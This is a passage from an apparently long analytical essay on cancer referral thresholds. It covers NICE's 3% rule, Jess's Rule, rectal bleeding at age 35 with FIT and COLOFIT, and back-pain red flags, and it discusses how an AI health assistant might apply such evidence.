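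Another exception covers tests that a GP can order directly, such as a chest X-ray or a blood test. The threshold for these is lower because they do much less harm than a specialist investigation. A smoker over 40 with an unexplained cough gets an urgent chest X-ray, and a suspicious result leads to a referral. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* (Moore, Price and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether England had the resources for a lower threshold, assumes that 6% of such X-rays are positive. The X-ray therefore spares most of these patients a specialist appointment.

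### What patients would choose, and what it would cost

Patients seem to want investigation at risks much lower than 3%. For *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks, Hollinghurst and colleagues recruited 3,469 people aged 40 or over at 26 English general practices. Each participant read up to three descriptions of imaginary symptoms, which gave the risk of cancer (1%, 2%, 5% or 10%), the test, the likely treatment and the prognosis. In the first scenario they read, 88% chose to have the test. Taken at face value, this puts most people's threshold below 1%, so they would accept at least 99 needless investigations to find one cancer.

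That reading is probably too generous. Across the three cancers in the study, people were hardly more likely to choose the test at 10% than at 1%, so many of them may have been responding to the word "cancer" rather than the number. The stated risk clearly mattered only for bowel cancer. The University of Exeter's *Most patients want cancer testing, even if symptoms are low risk* suggests this was because the bowel test is so demanding. If so, people do weigh H when they can picture it. They were not asked to weigh the delay their own test might cause someone else. NICE's committee had to consider that delay, and an assistant advising one user at a time could easily leave it out.

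Moore and colleagues estimated how much extra work a lower threshold would bring. They searched the 2016 records of 150,921 English adults aged 40 or over for symptoms and test results linked to 11 cancers. At a 3% threshold, 5,682 cases per 100,000 people qualified for urgent investigation. The figure rose by only 8%, to 6,156, at a 2% threshold, but more than doubled, to 12,932, at 1%.

The records do not show how many cancers the extra investigations would find, but the number can be estimated roughly. If cases between 2% and 3% have an average risk of 2.5%, lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would add 474 investigations and find about 12 more cancers per 100,000 people. If cases between 1% and 2% average 1.5%, lowering it again to 1% would add 6,776 investigations and find about 100 more cancers per 100,000. Some of those 100 patients would already get an X-ray or another simple test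 under the present rules, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, far more cancers seem to lie in the 1% to 2% band than in the 2% to 3% band, and finding them would be expensive. The number of people in the sample who qualified for investigation of the gullet or stomach rose from 211 at the 3% threshold to 5,044 at 1%, and GPs have no simple test that could reduce that number.

Willie Hamilton co-authored with Moore and Price, led CAPER, was the clinical lead for the 2015 guideline and worked on the survey of patients. Much of the published case for the threshold therefore comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

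### How many cancers the rules find

NICE advises GPs to tell patients, where appropriate, that most people they refer turn out not to have cancer. Moore and colleagues report 1.88 million urgent suspected-cancer appointments in England in the year to March 2017. NICE puts new cancers in the whole UK, excluding skin cancers, at more than 300,000 a year. Even if doctors had found all of these through urgent appointments, they would account for only about one appointment in six. The true share must be well below that, because doctors also find many cancers through screening, routine referrals and emergency admissions.

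The chance of a cancer diagnosis varies widely between symptoms. In Barclay and colleagues' data, 12.5% of people who reported a breast lump were diagnosed with cancer within a year, as were 10.7% of those with blood in the urine and 1.7% of those with fatigue. These percentages cover everyone who told a GP about the symptom, whether or not the GP referred them.

A high yield doesn't show how many cancers a rule misses. In *Phenotypes and rates of cancer-relevant symptoms and tests*, Barclay, Renzi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the records of 22,601 people with cancer. In the year before diagnosis, 23% had consulted a GP about at least one of nine "alarm" symptoms, such as a breast lump or difficulty swallowing, and 40% about at least one of twelve vaguer symptoms, including cough, fatigue and abdominal pain. Nearly half had no record of any of the 21 symptoms.

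The true shares are higher because coded records miss up to 20% of specific symptoms and up to 30% of vague ones, according to Moore and colleagues. If the lists had missed 20% of people with an alarm symptom, the 23% would become 28%. NG12 would still cover more people than that, because it also includes abnormal blood tests and combinations of vaguer symptoms. But an assistant that escalated only for the classic alarm symptoms would probably not escalate for most people with cancer. Barclay and colleagues cite an estimate that around half of cancer patients first go to a doctor with vague symptoms.

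Hamilton calls these "low-risk-but-not-no-risk" symptoms. Referring everyone who has one would overwhelm hospitals, but ignoring them would miss a large share of cancers. The usual answer is a cheap test or a planned review. NICE recommends considering a review for people whose symptoms raise the risk of cancer but do not meet the criteria for referral. The GP can fix a date, or ask the patient to return if the symptoms persist, worsen or continue to cause concern. This is called safety netting, and an assistant could easily offer it.

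Moore and colleagues cite research that associated higher referral rates with lower cancer mortality, but it is harder to establish whether more referrals save lives. Practices that refer readily may have more time for each patient, or patients who are wealthier and seek help sooner. They may also find more slow-growing tumours. If researchers measure deaths among people diagnosed with cancer, these extra cases lower the practice's death rate even if nobody lives longer. Earlier diagnosis can also lengthen measured survival because the count starts sooner.

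Moore and colleagues cite a modelling study of delays during the COVID-19 pandemic, which estimated that a two-month delay would reduce one-year survival by between 1.4% and 5.0% for breast cancer, depending on age, and by between 9.1% and 11.6% for bladder cancer. They suggest that diagnosing patients even one week sooner might improve survival by as much as 1%, provided that faster diagnosis helps about as much as delay harms. They also warn that 8% more investigations may not bring an 8% improvement in how early doctors find cancer. The difference between breast and bladder cancer is another reason to doubt that one ratio of benefit to harm fits all cancers.

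### A list of rules or a risk calculator

When the guideline appeared, Julia Hippisley-Cox, a professor of general practice, criticised it for discarding information. She had led the development of QCancer, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from several symptoms and facts such as age, smoking and family history. She also directed a company, ClinRisk, so she was not neutral. Hippisley-Cox argued that NICE's age limits would miss lung cancers in people under 40 and breast cancers in women under 50. She added that nobody knew the sensitivity of NICE's approach, because it was based on the PPVs of simple combinations.

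Barclay and colleagues' 2024 study shows that a single age limit can hide large differences in risk. They modelled the age, in five-year steps, at which people with each symptom reach a 3% risk of being diagnosed with any cancer within a year. The table compares these ages with those at which NG12 recommends action.

| Symptom | Age in NG12 | Men who never smoked | Men who have smoked | Women who never smoked | Women who have smoked |
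|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coughing up blood | 40 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 55 |
| Difficulty swallowing | Any | 55 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| Jaundice | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Unexplained weight loss | 60 | 55 or 60 | 55 | 65 | 60 |

(The study gives two different ages for weight loss in men who never smoked.)

For coughing up blood, the guideline calls for referral at an age 15 to 25 years younger than the age at which the modelled risk reaches 3%. A 45-year-old woman who has never smoked is referred just as a 70-year-old man who has smoked all his life is, although her risk is well below 3%. For weight loss, the rule excludes a 57-year-old man who has smoked because he is too young, although his risk is above 3%, and includes a 61-year-old woman who has never smoked, although her risk is below 3%. This comparison is only approximate, because the NG12 rule requires a loss of more than 5% of body weight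 and the study counted any recorded loss.

NICE defends its short list of risk factors by arguing that other factors do not change how cancer presents. In the evidence it reviewed, only age, and smoking in the case of lung cancer, significantly affected how well symptoms predicted the disease. NICE added asbestos because exposure greatly raises the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. But a risk factor can move a patient over the 3% threshold without changing how cancer presents. Suppose a family history doubles the odds of a cancer before the patient has symptoms, and the likelihood ratio of the symptoms stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds after symptoms appear also double, so a PPV of 2% becomes 3.9%.

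But combining symptoms may help fewer people than Hippisley-Cox's argument suggests. In the 2024 study, only 1.2% of the patients with symptoms reported more than one of the 15 symptoms at the first visit, and another 2.5% reported a second within 30 days. Cancer was more common in these two groups (4.6% and 6.8%) than among patients with a single symptom (3.5%). GPs may not record every symptom, so the true share of patients with more than one could be larger. On these figures, though, most of a calculator's advantage would come from age, sex and smoking, which a rule could include in a slightly longer table.

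A calculator that applied the 3% threshold literally would also give the strange advice that every man who had smoked should be investigated each year from the age of 75. Such men reached a 3% risk at that age in the study's comparison group, which the researchers chose without regard to symptoms. Men of 80 who had smoked and were short of breath had about a 6% risk of a cancer diagnosis within a year, but about a 9% risk of dying in that time without one. Barclay and colleagues criticise QCancer and similar tools for leaving out the risk of death from other causes. Even when the probability of cancer is accurate, the decision to investigate should also depend on how much the particular patient could still gain from a diagnosis.

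The fairest test would have a calculator and the rules each refer the same number of people from the same records, then compare how many cancers each found. Hippisley-Cox's article does not include this comparison. The 2015 committee's expert advisers reported that nobody had run or was planning a trial of these tools in practice, and that there was little other evaluation. The tools also did not cover every cancer in the guideline, so the committee left them out. Barclay and colleagues think that a calculator may be better for decisions about individual patients, while average risks like theirs are more useful for writing policy.

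The practical case for rules is that busy GPs can remember and apply them, and that others can check whether they did. Moore and colleagues made such a check and counted about 20% more people who met the criteria than the NHS recorded as referred. This gives a health service somewhere to start looking, though it does not prove that GPs missed a fifth of eligible patients, since some of those they referred may not have met the criteria. Simplicity is a weaker argument for NG12 as a whole, because the current version runs to 101 pages. Hippisley-Cox reports that NHS England and two large cancer charities doubted whether GPs could ever put such long and complicated guidance into practice.

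Software can handle 101 pages, and an assistant can ask about smoking as easily as about a cough. So for an AI system, the choice depends less on simplicity than on whether the probabilities are right. A calculator developed on patients' records is more trustworthy in this respect than a language model's own guess, but it would still need checking on the people who use the assistant.

### The 2026 age limit and Jess's Rule

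NICE has continued to base rules on the threshold. In May 2025 it replaced the urgent endoscopy for difficulty swallowing with a full suspected-cancer referral, again citing a risk of 3% or more. In April 2026 it rewrote the recommendation on unexplained weight loss, which previously had no age limit. GPs should now offer urgent investigation or referral to people aged 60 or over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months.

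The evidence came from one large British study, which found PPVs of at least 3% in that group. It had no data on sensitivity or specificity, and NICE rated the certainty as low. The committee hoped the age limit would reduce unnecessary referrals. It acknowledged that the rule no longer covered adults under 60, but thought safety netting would protect them.

Other parts of the guideline also cover these patients. A 45-year-old who has ever smoked and has unexplained weight loss should get an urgent chest X-ray, and anyone aged 50 or over with unexplained weight loss should get a home stool test. An assistant that looked up only the new recommendation would wrongly tell a 55-year-old with unexplained weight loss that no rule applied. Unexplained loss of appetite still leads to urgent investigation in adults of any age, so asking about appetite could change the advice.

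Health officials introduced "Jess's Rule" in September 2025. In NHS England's *Letter* (2025) announcing it, they encourage GPs to think again when a patient comes back for the third time with the same symptom or concern. The rule does not depend on age or on any probability. It is named after Jessica Brady, who died of cancer in December 2020, aged 27. She had had 20 appointments with her GP practice in the previous five months, but she was diagnosed only after she paid for a private referral, three weeks before her death.

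On the third visit the GP should reconsider what the patient has said, examine the patient in person if earlier appointments were remote, and check for red flags regardless of age. The GP can then ask a colleague for an opinion or refer the patient if that seems appropriate. NHS England acknowledges that many practices already work this way. It gives no PPV for a third visit and does not make referral automatic.

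The threshold formula can still justify Jess's Rule. To use invented figures, suppose a woman in her twenties has a 0.02% chance of cancer at her first visit, and each return with the same unexplained symptom triples the odds. By the third visit her risk is about 0.18%, far too low for a referral under the 3% rule. But Jess's Rule only requires a fresh review of her case at that point. The review is justified if the benefit of finding a cancer outweighs the burden of about 550 such reviews, which is plausible when each one takes a GP a few minutes. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could count the visits, but it cannot physically examine her, so on the third occasion it would have to send her to someone who can.

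## Rectal bleeding before the age of 50

Suppose a 35-year-old man tells an AI assistant that he has seen bright red blood on the toilet paper several times this month, and asks whether it could be cancer. He almost certainly has haemorrhoids or a small tear. But bleeding is one of the best-known signs of bowel cancer, which is rare at his age but becoming more common. Jess's Rule does not apply because he has not yet asked a doctor about it, and he is too young for NG12's rule on rectal bleeding.

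### How rare bowel cancer is at 35

*The diagnostic accuracy of the faecal immunochemical test* (Barlow, Messenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that adults under 50 now account for 10% of new bowel cancer diagnoses in the UK, up from 5% in 2017, although the total has fallen slightly. The odds of developing the disease are three times as high for people born in the mid-1980s as for those born in the mid-1960s. The reason is unknown, but researchers suspect diet, lack of exercise and antibiotics, among other causes.

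Most of these younger patients are in their forties. Hospitals in part of south-west England diagnosed 528 people under 50 between January 2021 and October 2024. Of these, 392 were in their forties, 117 were in their thirties and 19 were under 30.

Current yearly rates by age are harder to find. *The risk of colorectal cancer with symptoms at different ages* (Hamilton, Lancashire and colleagues, 2009) gives national rates for 2003. About 26 in 100,000 men aged 30 to 59 developed bowel cancer that year, compared with 190 in their sixties, 350 in their seventies and 430 aged 80 or over. Rates for women were lower at every age. The youngest age band is too wide to show the risk for a 35-year-old, and the figures predate most of the rise.

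*Clinical features of bowel disease in patients aged <50 years* (Stapley, Rubin and colleagues, 2017) reports more than 2,300 bowel cancer diagnoses a year in people under 50 in the UK. If that number has since doubled, as the under-50s' share of diagnoses has, and 22% of these patients are in their thirties, as in the south-west, about 1,000 people in their thirties now develop bowel cancer each year. The UK has about 9 million people of that age, so their base rate is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year.

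### What bleeding adds

Stapley and colleagues studied the GP records of people aged 18 to 49. They compared 1,661 patients who had bowel cancer and 9,578 who had inflammatory bowel disease (Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis) to people of the same age and sex from the same practices. They analysed the two conditions together because both cause bleeding and doctors diagnose both by colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

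In the year before diagnosis, 23.6% of the patients reported rectal bleeding, compared with 0.7% of the comparison group, a likelihood ratio of about 32. For cancer alone, after adjustment for other symptoms and test results, bleeding multiplied the odds by 54 (95% confidence interval 26 to 110).

The positive predictive value of rectal bleeding was 1.2% for bowel cancer and inflammatory bowel disease combined. Inflammatory bowel disease is five or six times as common as bowel cancer in this age group, and bleeding raises the odds of both by similar amounts, so the chance of cancer alone is probably only about 0.2%.

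Two other calculations give similar answers for a man of 35. Multiplying a base rate of 1 in 10,000 by 32 gives 0.3%. Barlow and colleagues followed 11,693 people in their thirties whose GPs had ordered a stool test for various bowel symptoms, and 18 of them (0.15%) were diagnosed with cancer within a year. If he sees a GP, his risk is therefore probably between 0.15% and 0.3%.

The risk is much higher in older patients. Hamilton, Round and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis*, found a PPV of 1.4% for bleeding in patients aged 40 to 69 and 4.8% from the age of 70. But scaling these figures down in proportion to the base rate would underestimate the risk in younger patients. In the 2009 study, bowel cancer was 16 times as common in the oldest men as in the youngest group, but the PPVs of symptoms differed by much less, because the likelihood ratios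 fell with age. The researchers think they fell because harmless causes of the same symptoms become more common with age. Bleeding at 35 is therefore stronger evidence of cancer than bleeding at 75, which partly offsets the lower base rate.

Demb, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Red Flag Signs and Symptoms for Patients With Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, reviewed 81 studies of early-onset colorectal cancer. *The Changing Global Epidemiology of Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, reports that in their combined results 45% of patients had bleeding, 40% had abdominal pain and 27% had a change in bowel habits. The time from first symptom to diagnosis averaged 6.4 months, with a median of 4. Demb and colleagues could not combine the estimates of how much each symptom raises the risk, because the studies compared such different groups.

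Some of that delay happens after the patient has seen a doctor. Stapley and colleagues cite a survey of 401 UK patients diagnosed before 50, in which 20% had gone to their GP at least five times before being referred. GPs had referred 54% of the men after fewer than three consultations, but only 35% of the women.

### The people who ask a chatbot

All these probabilities come from people who told a doctor about their symptoms. The closest estimate for everyone else comes from a Danish study, *Predictive values of colorectal cancer alarm symptoms in the general population* (2019). Rasmussen, Haastrup and colleagues asked a random sample of people aged 40 or over which symptoms they had had in the past four weeks, then checked the national cancer registry for the following year. Of the 37,455 who answered, 1,378 had noticed rectal bleeding, and 8 of those developed bowel cancer. The PPV was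 0.6%, a quarter of the 2.4% for GP patients of the same ages in Hamilton and Round's study. With only eight cancers, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.1%.

The likelihood ratio was 3.4, compared with 32 in Stapley and colleagues' younger patients. Age explains some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the survey counted every streak of blood, including many that nobody would mention to a GP. Bleeding is weaker evidence of cancer when harmless bleeding is common in the comparison group.

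Among people in the Danish data with at least one of four specific symptoms (bleeding, abdominal pain and two kinds of change in the stool), 0.48% of those who had contacted a GP developed cancer, compared with 0.20% of those who had not. Part of this difference reflects age, since the figures among people under 75 were 0.31% and 0.20%.

If the Danish likelihood ratio held at age 35, the man's risk would be about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000. Based on the GP figures, it could be as high as 1 in 300. The same message to a chatbot could therefore come from someone at either level of risk. Someone who asks after one streak of blood resembles the Danish respondents, while someone who has bled for two months and is too embarrassed to let a doctor look is closer to the GP patients, and may be at higher risk than they are. An assistant can find out which group the man resembles by asking how long he has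 been bleeding, how often it happens and what has stopped him from seeing a doctor.

### A rule that already contains the base rate

For most possible symptoms of bowel cancer, NICE now tells GPs to start with a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), a home stool test for hidden blood. A result of at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool leads to a suspected-cancer referral. Unexplained rectal bleeding alone qualifies a patient for the test from the age of 50, but younger patients must also have unexplained abdominal pain or weight loss.

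NICE's age limit crudely accounts for the base rate. A model that applied the rule and then lowered its estimate because cancer is rare in young people would be counting age twice. For example, a 45-year-old with rectal bleeding and weight loss qualifies for FIT, and the model should not discourage him from taking the test because of his age. NICE has already accounted for that by requiring a second symptom.

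The 35-year-old who has only bleeding presents the opposite problem. An assistant that applied the rule literally would find that he met no criterion, and could easily report this as "no red flags", the phrase that misled Warren Tierney. But GPs use the rule to decide who should get a particular test, so it doesn't determine whether someone should see a GP in the first place. NG12's advice to consider a review also applies to him.

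He might also qualify for FIT if he has a change in bowel habit, iron-deficiency anaemia or an abdominal mass, any of which leads to the test at any age. Looser stools since the bleeding began would count as a change in bowel habit. A rectal mass can lead to referral without a stool test. In Stapley and colleagues' study, it was associated with 190 times the odds of cancer, though there were so few cases that the true figure could be as low as 51. An assistant can ask about his bowel habits, but finding a mass requires an examination.

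Guidelines also conflict. Stapley and colleagues noted in 2017 that NICE's guidance on irritable bowel syndrome recommended referring all patients with unexplained rectal bleeding. An assistant that retrieved that document would have recommended referring the man to a specialist, while one that retrieved NG12 would have found nothing that applied to him.

When NICE adopted the present FIT criteria in 2023, it acknowledged a lack of evidence on using the test in people under 40 and asked for more research. In April 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether it was working with NICE on a stand-alone rule for suspected bowel cancer, including for patients under 50. The health minister Zubir Ahmed replied on 24 April that NICE had no current plans to introduce one or to update NG12, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bowel Cancer* (2026).

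### What a delay costs, and what a false alarm costs

Rasmussen and colleagues cite five-year survival of 90% for bowel cancer that has not spread and 10% for cancer that has reached distant organs. Among Barlow and colleagues' patients whose stage was recorded, 69% already had advanced disease (stage III or IV). A few months' delay lowers survival by less, on average, than the gap between 90% and 10%, because it moves only some patients from one stage to the next and some tumours spread before they cause any symptoms.

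The evidence on delay is mixed. *Cost-effectiveness of FIT and a FIT-based model to optimise symptomatic diagnosis* (Thomas, Mandrik and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK study suggesting that mortality could be 30% to 50% higher when patients with high-risk symptoms wait more than three months. The study found no such association for other symptoms, and other research has not found one for symptomatic patients generally. Doctors refer the sickest patients fastest, which can make quick diagnosis look harmful and hide the damage from delay.

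Thomas and colleagues therefore simulated the harm of delayed diagnosis. In their model, cancers that doctors do not investigate urgently take an average of three months longer to diagnose, and some advance a stage in that time. They measured the harm in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Patients under 50 lost between 0.6 and 0.85 QALYs per delayed diagnosis, or roughly seven to ten months of healthy life. Patients over 70 lost less than 0.2, because older people have fewer years to lose.

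A false alarm does far less harm to each person, but affects many more people. Colonoscopy requires emptying the bowel beforehand, usually involves sedation, and carries a small risk of serious harm such as a perforated bowel. In one version of their model, Thomas and colleagues represented this burden by counting each colonoscopy as the loss of a full day of healthy life. A day seems reasonable for the procedure, but is probably too little for someone who spends three weeks waiting for it and fearing cancer.

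Unnecessary colonoscopies also use money that could be spent on other patients. The totals in the model imply that each urgent referral avoided saves the NHS about £590. At the £20,000 per QALY used by Thomas and colleagues, that could buy around 11 days of healthy life for other people, compared with the one day the patient loses by having an unnecessary colonoscopy.

Colonoscopy capacity is already short. Nursing in Practice's *NICE mandates FIT tests for all suspected cases of colorectal cancer* reports NICE's estimate that testing stools with FIT first would avoid 94,291 colonoscopy referrals a year, a quarter of the total. Chatbots could add back many of those referrals. If people in their thirties notice bleeding as often as the older Danes did, about 330,000 in the UK notice it in any four weeks. If assistants persuaded all of them to have FIT, about 38,000 would go on to colonoscopy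 at the false-positive rate Barlow and colleagues found in this age group. At a cancer risk of 1 in 3,000, doctors would find about 100 cancers among the 330,000 people tested.

### Three actions for a 35-year-old

The man can wait and watch for changes, see a doctor who considers a stool test (FIT), or go straight to colonoscopy. This comparison uses 100,000 men like him with a cancer risk of 0.15%, the lower of the two figures for GP patients, so 150 have cancer. It assumes that a prompt diagnosis gives each man with cancer another 0.7 QALYs, or about 255 days of healthy life. It also assumes that a colonoscopy takes away one day from everyone who has it, and that an appointment and a stool test take away a tenth of a day. For people in their thirties, Barlow and colleagues found that FIT had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 88.5%.

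| Action | Cancers found promptly | Colonoscopies in men without cancer | Healthy days lost | Healthy days gained | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with safety netting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| See a doctor and have FIT | 133 | 11,500 | 21,600 | 34,000 | +12,400 |
| Go straight to colonoscopy | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 | 38,300 | −61,700 |

FIT is the best option even though it misses 17 cancers. Going straight to colonoscopy would find those 17, but 88,000 more healthy men would have the procedure. With waiting, safety netting should bring most of the 150 men with cancer back for diagnosis when their bleeding continues, so the gains in the table come from finding the cancers sooner.

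The threshold formula explains the result. For colonoscopy, H is one day and B is 255 days, which gives a threshold of about 0.4%, well above the man's risk of 0.15%. For FIT, a healthy man loses a tenth of a day on the test and has an 11.5% chance of losing another day to a colonoscopy, so H is about 0.2 days. A man with cancer keeps 89% of the benefit, so B is 227 days. The threshold falls to about 0.09%, and the man's risk is high enough to justify the test.

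The test is useful because its result changes what he should do next. A positive FIT raises his risk to 1.2%, which is above the threshold for colonoscopy, while a negative one lowers it to about 0.02%, so he can wait. Barlow and colleagues estimated that nobody under 40 reached the 3% threshold NICE uses for most cancers, however much blood the test found. But NICE tells GPs to refer an adult of any age whose FIT is positive, so in practice the threshold for young patients is much lower than 3%.

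Several of these inputs are uncertain. The sensitivity is based on 18 cancers, of which FIT detected 16, and its confidence interval is 65% to 99%. The specificity comes from people with all kinds of bowel symptoms, and could be lower in people with visible bleeding, because blood from haemorrhoids may turn the test positive. NICE's committee still considered FIT appropriate for patients with rectal bleeding. But if the specificity were only 75%, the threshold for FIT would rise to 0.15%, the same as his risk, and testing and waiting would be equally good. However, young patients wait longer for a diagnosis than the three months in Thomas and colleagues' model, so a prompt diagnosis could benefit them more than the model estimates. If the benefit were twice as large, both thresholds would halve.

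The answer also depends on how his risk compares with that of other people who ask. At the Danish risk of 0.03%, waiting is better than FIT. So an assistant could reasonably tell someone with a single streak of blood and no other symptoms to watch for more bleeding, and tell someone who has bled repeatedly for a month to book a routine appointment. It should tell both to see a doctor sooner if they have pain, weight loss, a change in bowel habit or bleeding that does not stop.

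These figures count only the patient's own gains and losses. Including the cost to the NHS raises the threshold for colonoscopy from 0.4% to about 4.4%, and the threshold for FIT to about 1% if the appointment and test together cost £50. From the health service's point of view, NICE's decision not to offer FIT for bleeding alone at 35 looks sensible, at least for cancer. An assistant's advice to millions of users has the effect of a policy, and it will tend to use the lower thresholds unless its developers decide otherwise.

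The man is several times as likely to have inflammatory bowel disease as cancer, and it also gets worse when doctors find it late. When Thomas and colleagues used limited data to add this disease and precancerous polyps to their model, the best strategy changed to referring everyone urgently. Stapley and colleagues suggest a less drastic step, a calprotectin test, for patients whose combined risk of cancer and inflammatory bowel disease is between 1% and 3%, which includes people under 50 with bleeding alone. This is another stool test the GP can order. It detects inflammation, and has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 94% for inflammatory bowel disease. They also recommend a blood count, because bleeding together with anaemia or a high platelet count carries a combined risk above 3%. These tests make the appointment more useful than the calculation for cancer alone suggests.

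A negative FIT can also miss polyps. *Faecal immunochemical testing for haemoglobin in detecting bowel polyps in symptomatic patients* reports on 3,496 people with suspected cancer symptoms who had both FIT and a full investigation. Even at a cut-off of 4 micrograms, lower than the one NICE uses, the test detected only 35% of those with polyps and 47% of those with high-risk polyps. If the bleeding continues after a negative result, the man should go back.

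### COLOFIT, a calibrated alternative

The cut-off of 10 micrograms is the same for a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old. Crooks, West and colleagues (2025), in *COLOFIT*, replaced it with a model that estimates each patient's risk of a bowel cancer diagnosis within a year. They built the model from the records of 34,435 people whom GPs in Nottingham had tested. It combines the amount of blood in the stool with age, sex, platelet count and the average size of the red blood cells, which are smaller when the body is short of iron.

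The same FIT result can indicate very different risks of colorectal cancer, depending on the patient's age and blood test results. For a woman with a FIT result of 40 micrograms and normal blood tests, COLOFIT gives a risk of 0.3% at the age of 30, 1.5% at 60 and 2.7% at 80. If the 30-year-old also has small red cells and a high platelet count, her risk is 1.9%.

In the Nottingham data, a cut-off of 10 micrograms corresponded to a cancer risk of 0.64%. Crooks and colleagues calculated that investigating everyone above that risk, instead of everyone above 10 micrograms, would spare about 4,700 people without cancer a colonoscopy per 100,000 tests. Doctors would miss about 9 more cancers, a difference small enough to be chance. Raising the threshold to NICE's usual 3% would avoid another 9,800 colonoscopies but miss 115 more cancers, or one for every 85 colonoscopies avoided.

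Switching to COLOFIT would disadvantage young patients. The 30-year-old with 40 micrograms and normal blood tests gets a referral under NICE's rule but not under COLOFIT at a 0.64% threshold. Thomas and colleagues estimated that COLOFIT would detect slightly more cancers promptly than FIT alone, 27 per million people tested, and save £6.6 million. But patients as a whole would lose 45 QALYs, because prompt diagnoses would shift from people under 50 to people over 70, who gain less from them. The uncertainty range for the QALY estimate includes a gain.

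This can happen even if every probability is correct, because COLOFIT as tested uses one threshold for everyone. If NICE's reasoning for a lower threshold in children were applied here, the threshold for patients under 50 would be at most about a third of the threshold for those over 70. Thomas and colleagues' results support a smaller adjustment. In their main analysis, which included the costs of referrals and treatment, the most cost-effective threshold was only slightly lower for younger patients and was above 3% at every age.

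The predicted probabilities can also be wrong. In *External validation of the COLOFIT colorectal cancer risk prediction model*, Tamm, Shine and colleagues (2025) tested COLOFIT on 51,477 patients in Oxford and found 52% more cancers than it predicted. Doctors there had at first tested mostly low-risk patients and collected many of the samples in pots that let the blood degrade. As the testing became more like Nottingham's, the gap shrank to 9% in the best period. With the threshold set to catch as many cancers as FIT alone, COLOFIT reduced referrals by 8% overall, but the effect ranged from 23% fewer to 2% more depending on the period. Tamm and colleagues recommend checking the model on local data before using it and monitoring it afterwards.

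An assistant cannot use COLOFIT to decide whether the 35-year-old should see a doctor. The model requires results from a stool test (FIT) and a blood count, which he has not had, and it does not include symptoms or family history. GPs in Nottingham could not order FIT for rectal bleeding until November 2021, the last month of data that Crooks and colleagues used to build the model, so it is based on very little data from patients like him. Once he has his results, an assistant could use COLOFIT to explain them. Thomas and colleagues say that any service adopting the model needs a robust plan for following up younger patients whom it does not investigate, and an assistant could help by asking him a few weeks later whether he is still bleeding.

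## Back pain, where most red flags predict little

Rectal bleeding multiplies a young GP patient's odds of serious bowel disease by about 32. Few red flags for back pain raise the odds of serious disease nearly that much, and some familiar ones hardly change them. Back pain is also extremely common. *Some Flags for Low Back Pain Screening Should be Yellow, Not Red* (Swiontkowski, 2018) reports that 85% of adults will have it at some point. An assistant that escalated for every flag would therefore send many healthy people for tests.

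Doctors use the flags mainly to look for a fractured vertebra, cancer in the spine, spinal infection and cauda equina syndrome, in which something compresses the nerves at the base of the spine.

### Most patients have a flag

Guidelines disagree about what the red flags are. Downie, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture*, counted 26 flags for fracture and 27 for cancer across eight guidelines, and no two guidelines had the same list. A developer who told an assistant to follow the red flags for back pain would have to choose which guideline's list to use.

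In *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009), Henschke, Maher and colleagues tested the flags on 1,172 consecutive patients with new low back pain at primary-care clinics in Sydney. Clinicians asked each patient 25 red-flag questions. The researchers followed the patients for 12 months and had a specialist review a random sample. Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious condition. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Large Study of Acute Back Pain Demonstrates Rarity of Serious Pathology* (2009) lists eight fractures, two cases of inflammatory arthritis and one of cauda equina syndrome, with no cancers or infections.

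But 80.4% of the patients had at least one flag, and at least half had two or more. Even if all 11 serious cases were among the 942 patients with a flag, having a flag would raise the risk only from 0.9% to 1.2%. This is largely because the list is long, and every extra question adds false alarms.

People who look for help online report red flags nearly as often. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, cite a web survey of internet users with back pain in which 68.2% reported at least one, most commonly foot weakness or unexplained weight loss. They suspect the figure is high partly because a survey offers no chance to ask people what they mean. Someone who ticks "foot weakness" may have a foot that drags or a leg that hurts too much to stand on, and a chatbot can ask which it is.

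Serious diagnoses were rare in Rhon and colleagues' study, which used the records of 1,214,604 adults who went to US military clinics with a new episode of low back pain between 2015 and 2019. Their average age was about 35. Within 90 days, 2.9% received a serious diagnosis, or 1.5% excluding urinary infections and gynaecological conditions such as endometriosis. About 0.5% had cancer, 0.2% had a vertebral fracture, and 187 people (1 in 6,500) had cauda equina syndrome.

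Some of these diagnoses probably had nothing to do with the back pain. The cancer figure includes cancers of the bladder, bowel, kidney, ovary and cervix, and many patients already had a serious diagnosis on record before the visit. But 90 days is too short to catch every slow-growing disease. The records don't include symptoms, so they can't be used to work out which red flags would have identified the patients who were ill.

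### What a flag does to a low base rate

*Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (Premkumar et al., 2018), the largest study of individual flags, reviewed 9,940 patients who had filled in a questionnaire at a specialist spine centre. According to Swiontkowski, more than 90% had at least one flag, but 8% had a serious diagnosis. Pain at night, which worries many patients, was unrelated to any particular diagnosis.

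*Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the study's figures for spinal cancer. It misstates the study's number of patients, but the likelihood ratios agree with the sensitivities and specificities beside them.

Downie and colleagues found a median base rate of 0.2% for spinal cancer in primary care, which is odds of 1 to 499. A history of cancer has a likelihood ratio of 7.25, which raises the odds to 7.25 to 499, or a probability of 1.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other flags and applies each one to 100,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer.

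| Flag | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cancer | Cancers caught (of 200) | People without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 50 | 1.06 | 0.21% | 143 | 67,300 |
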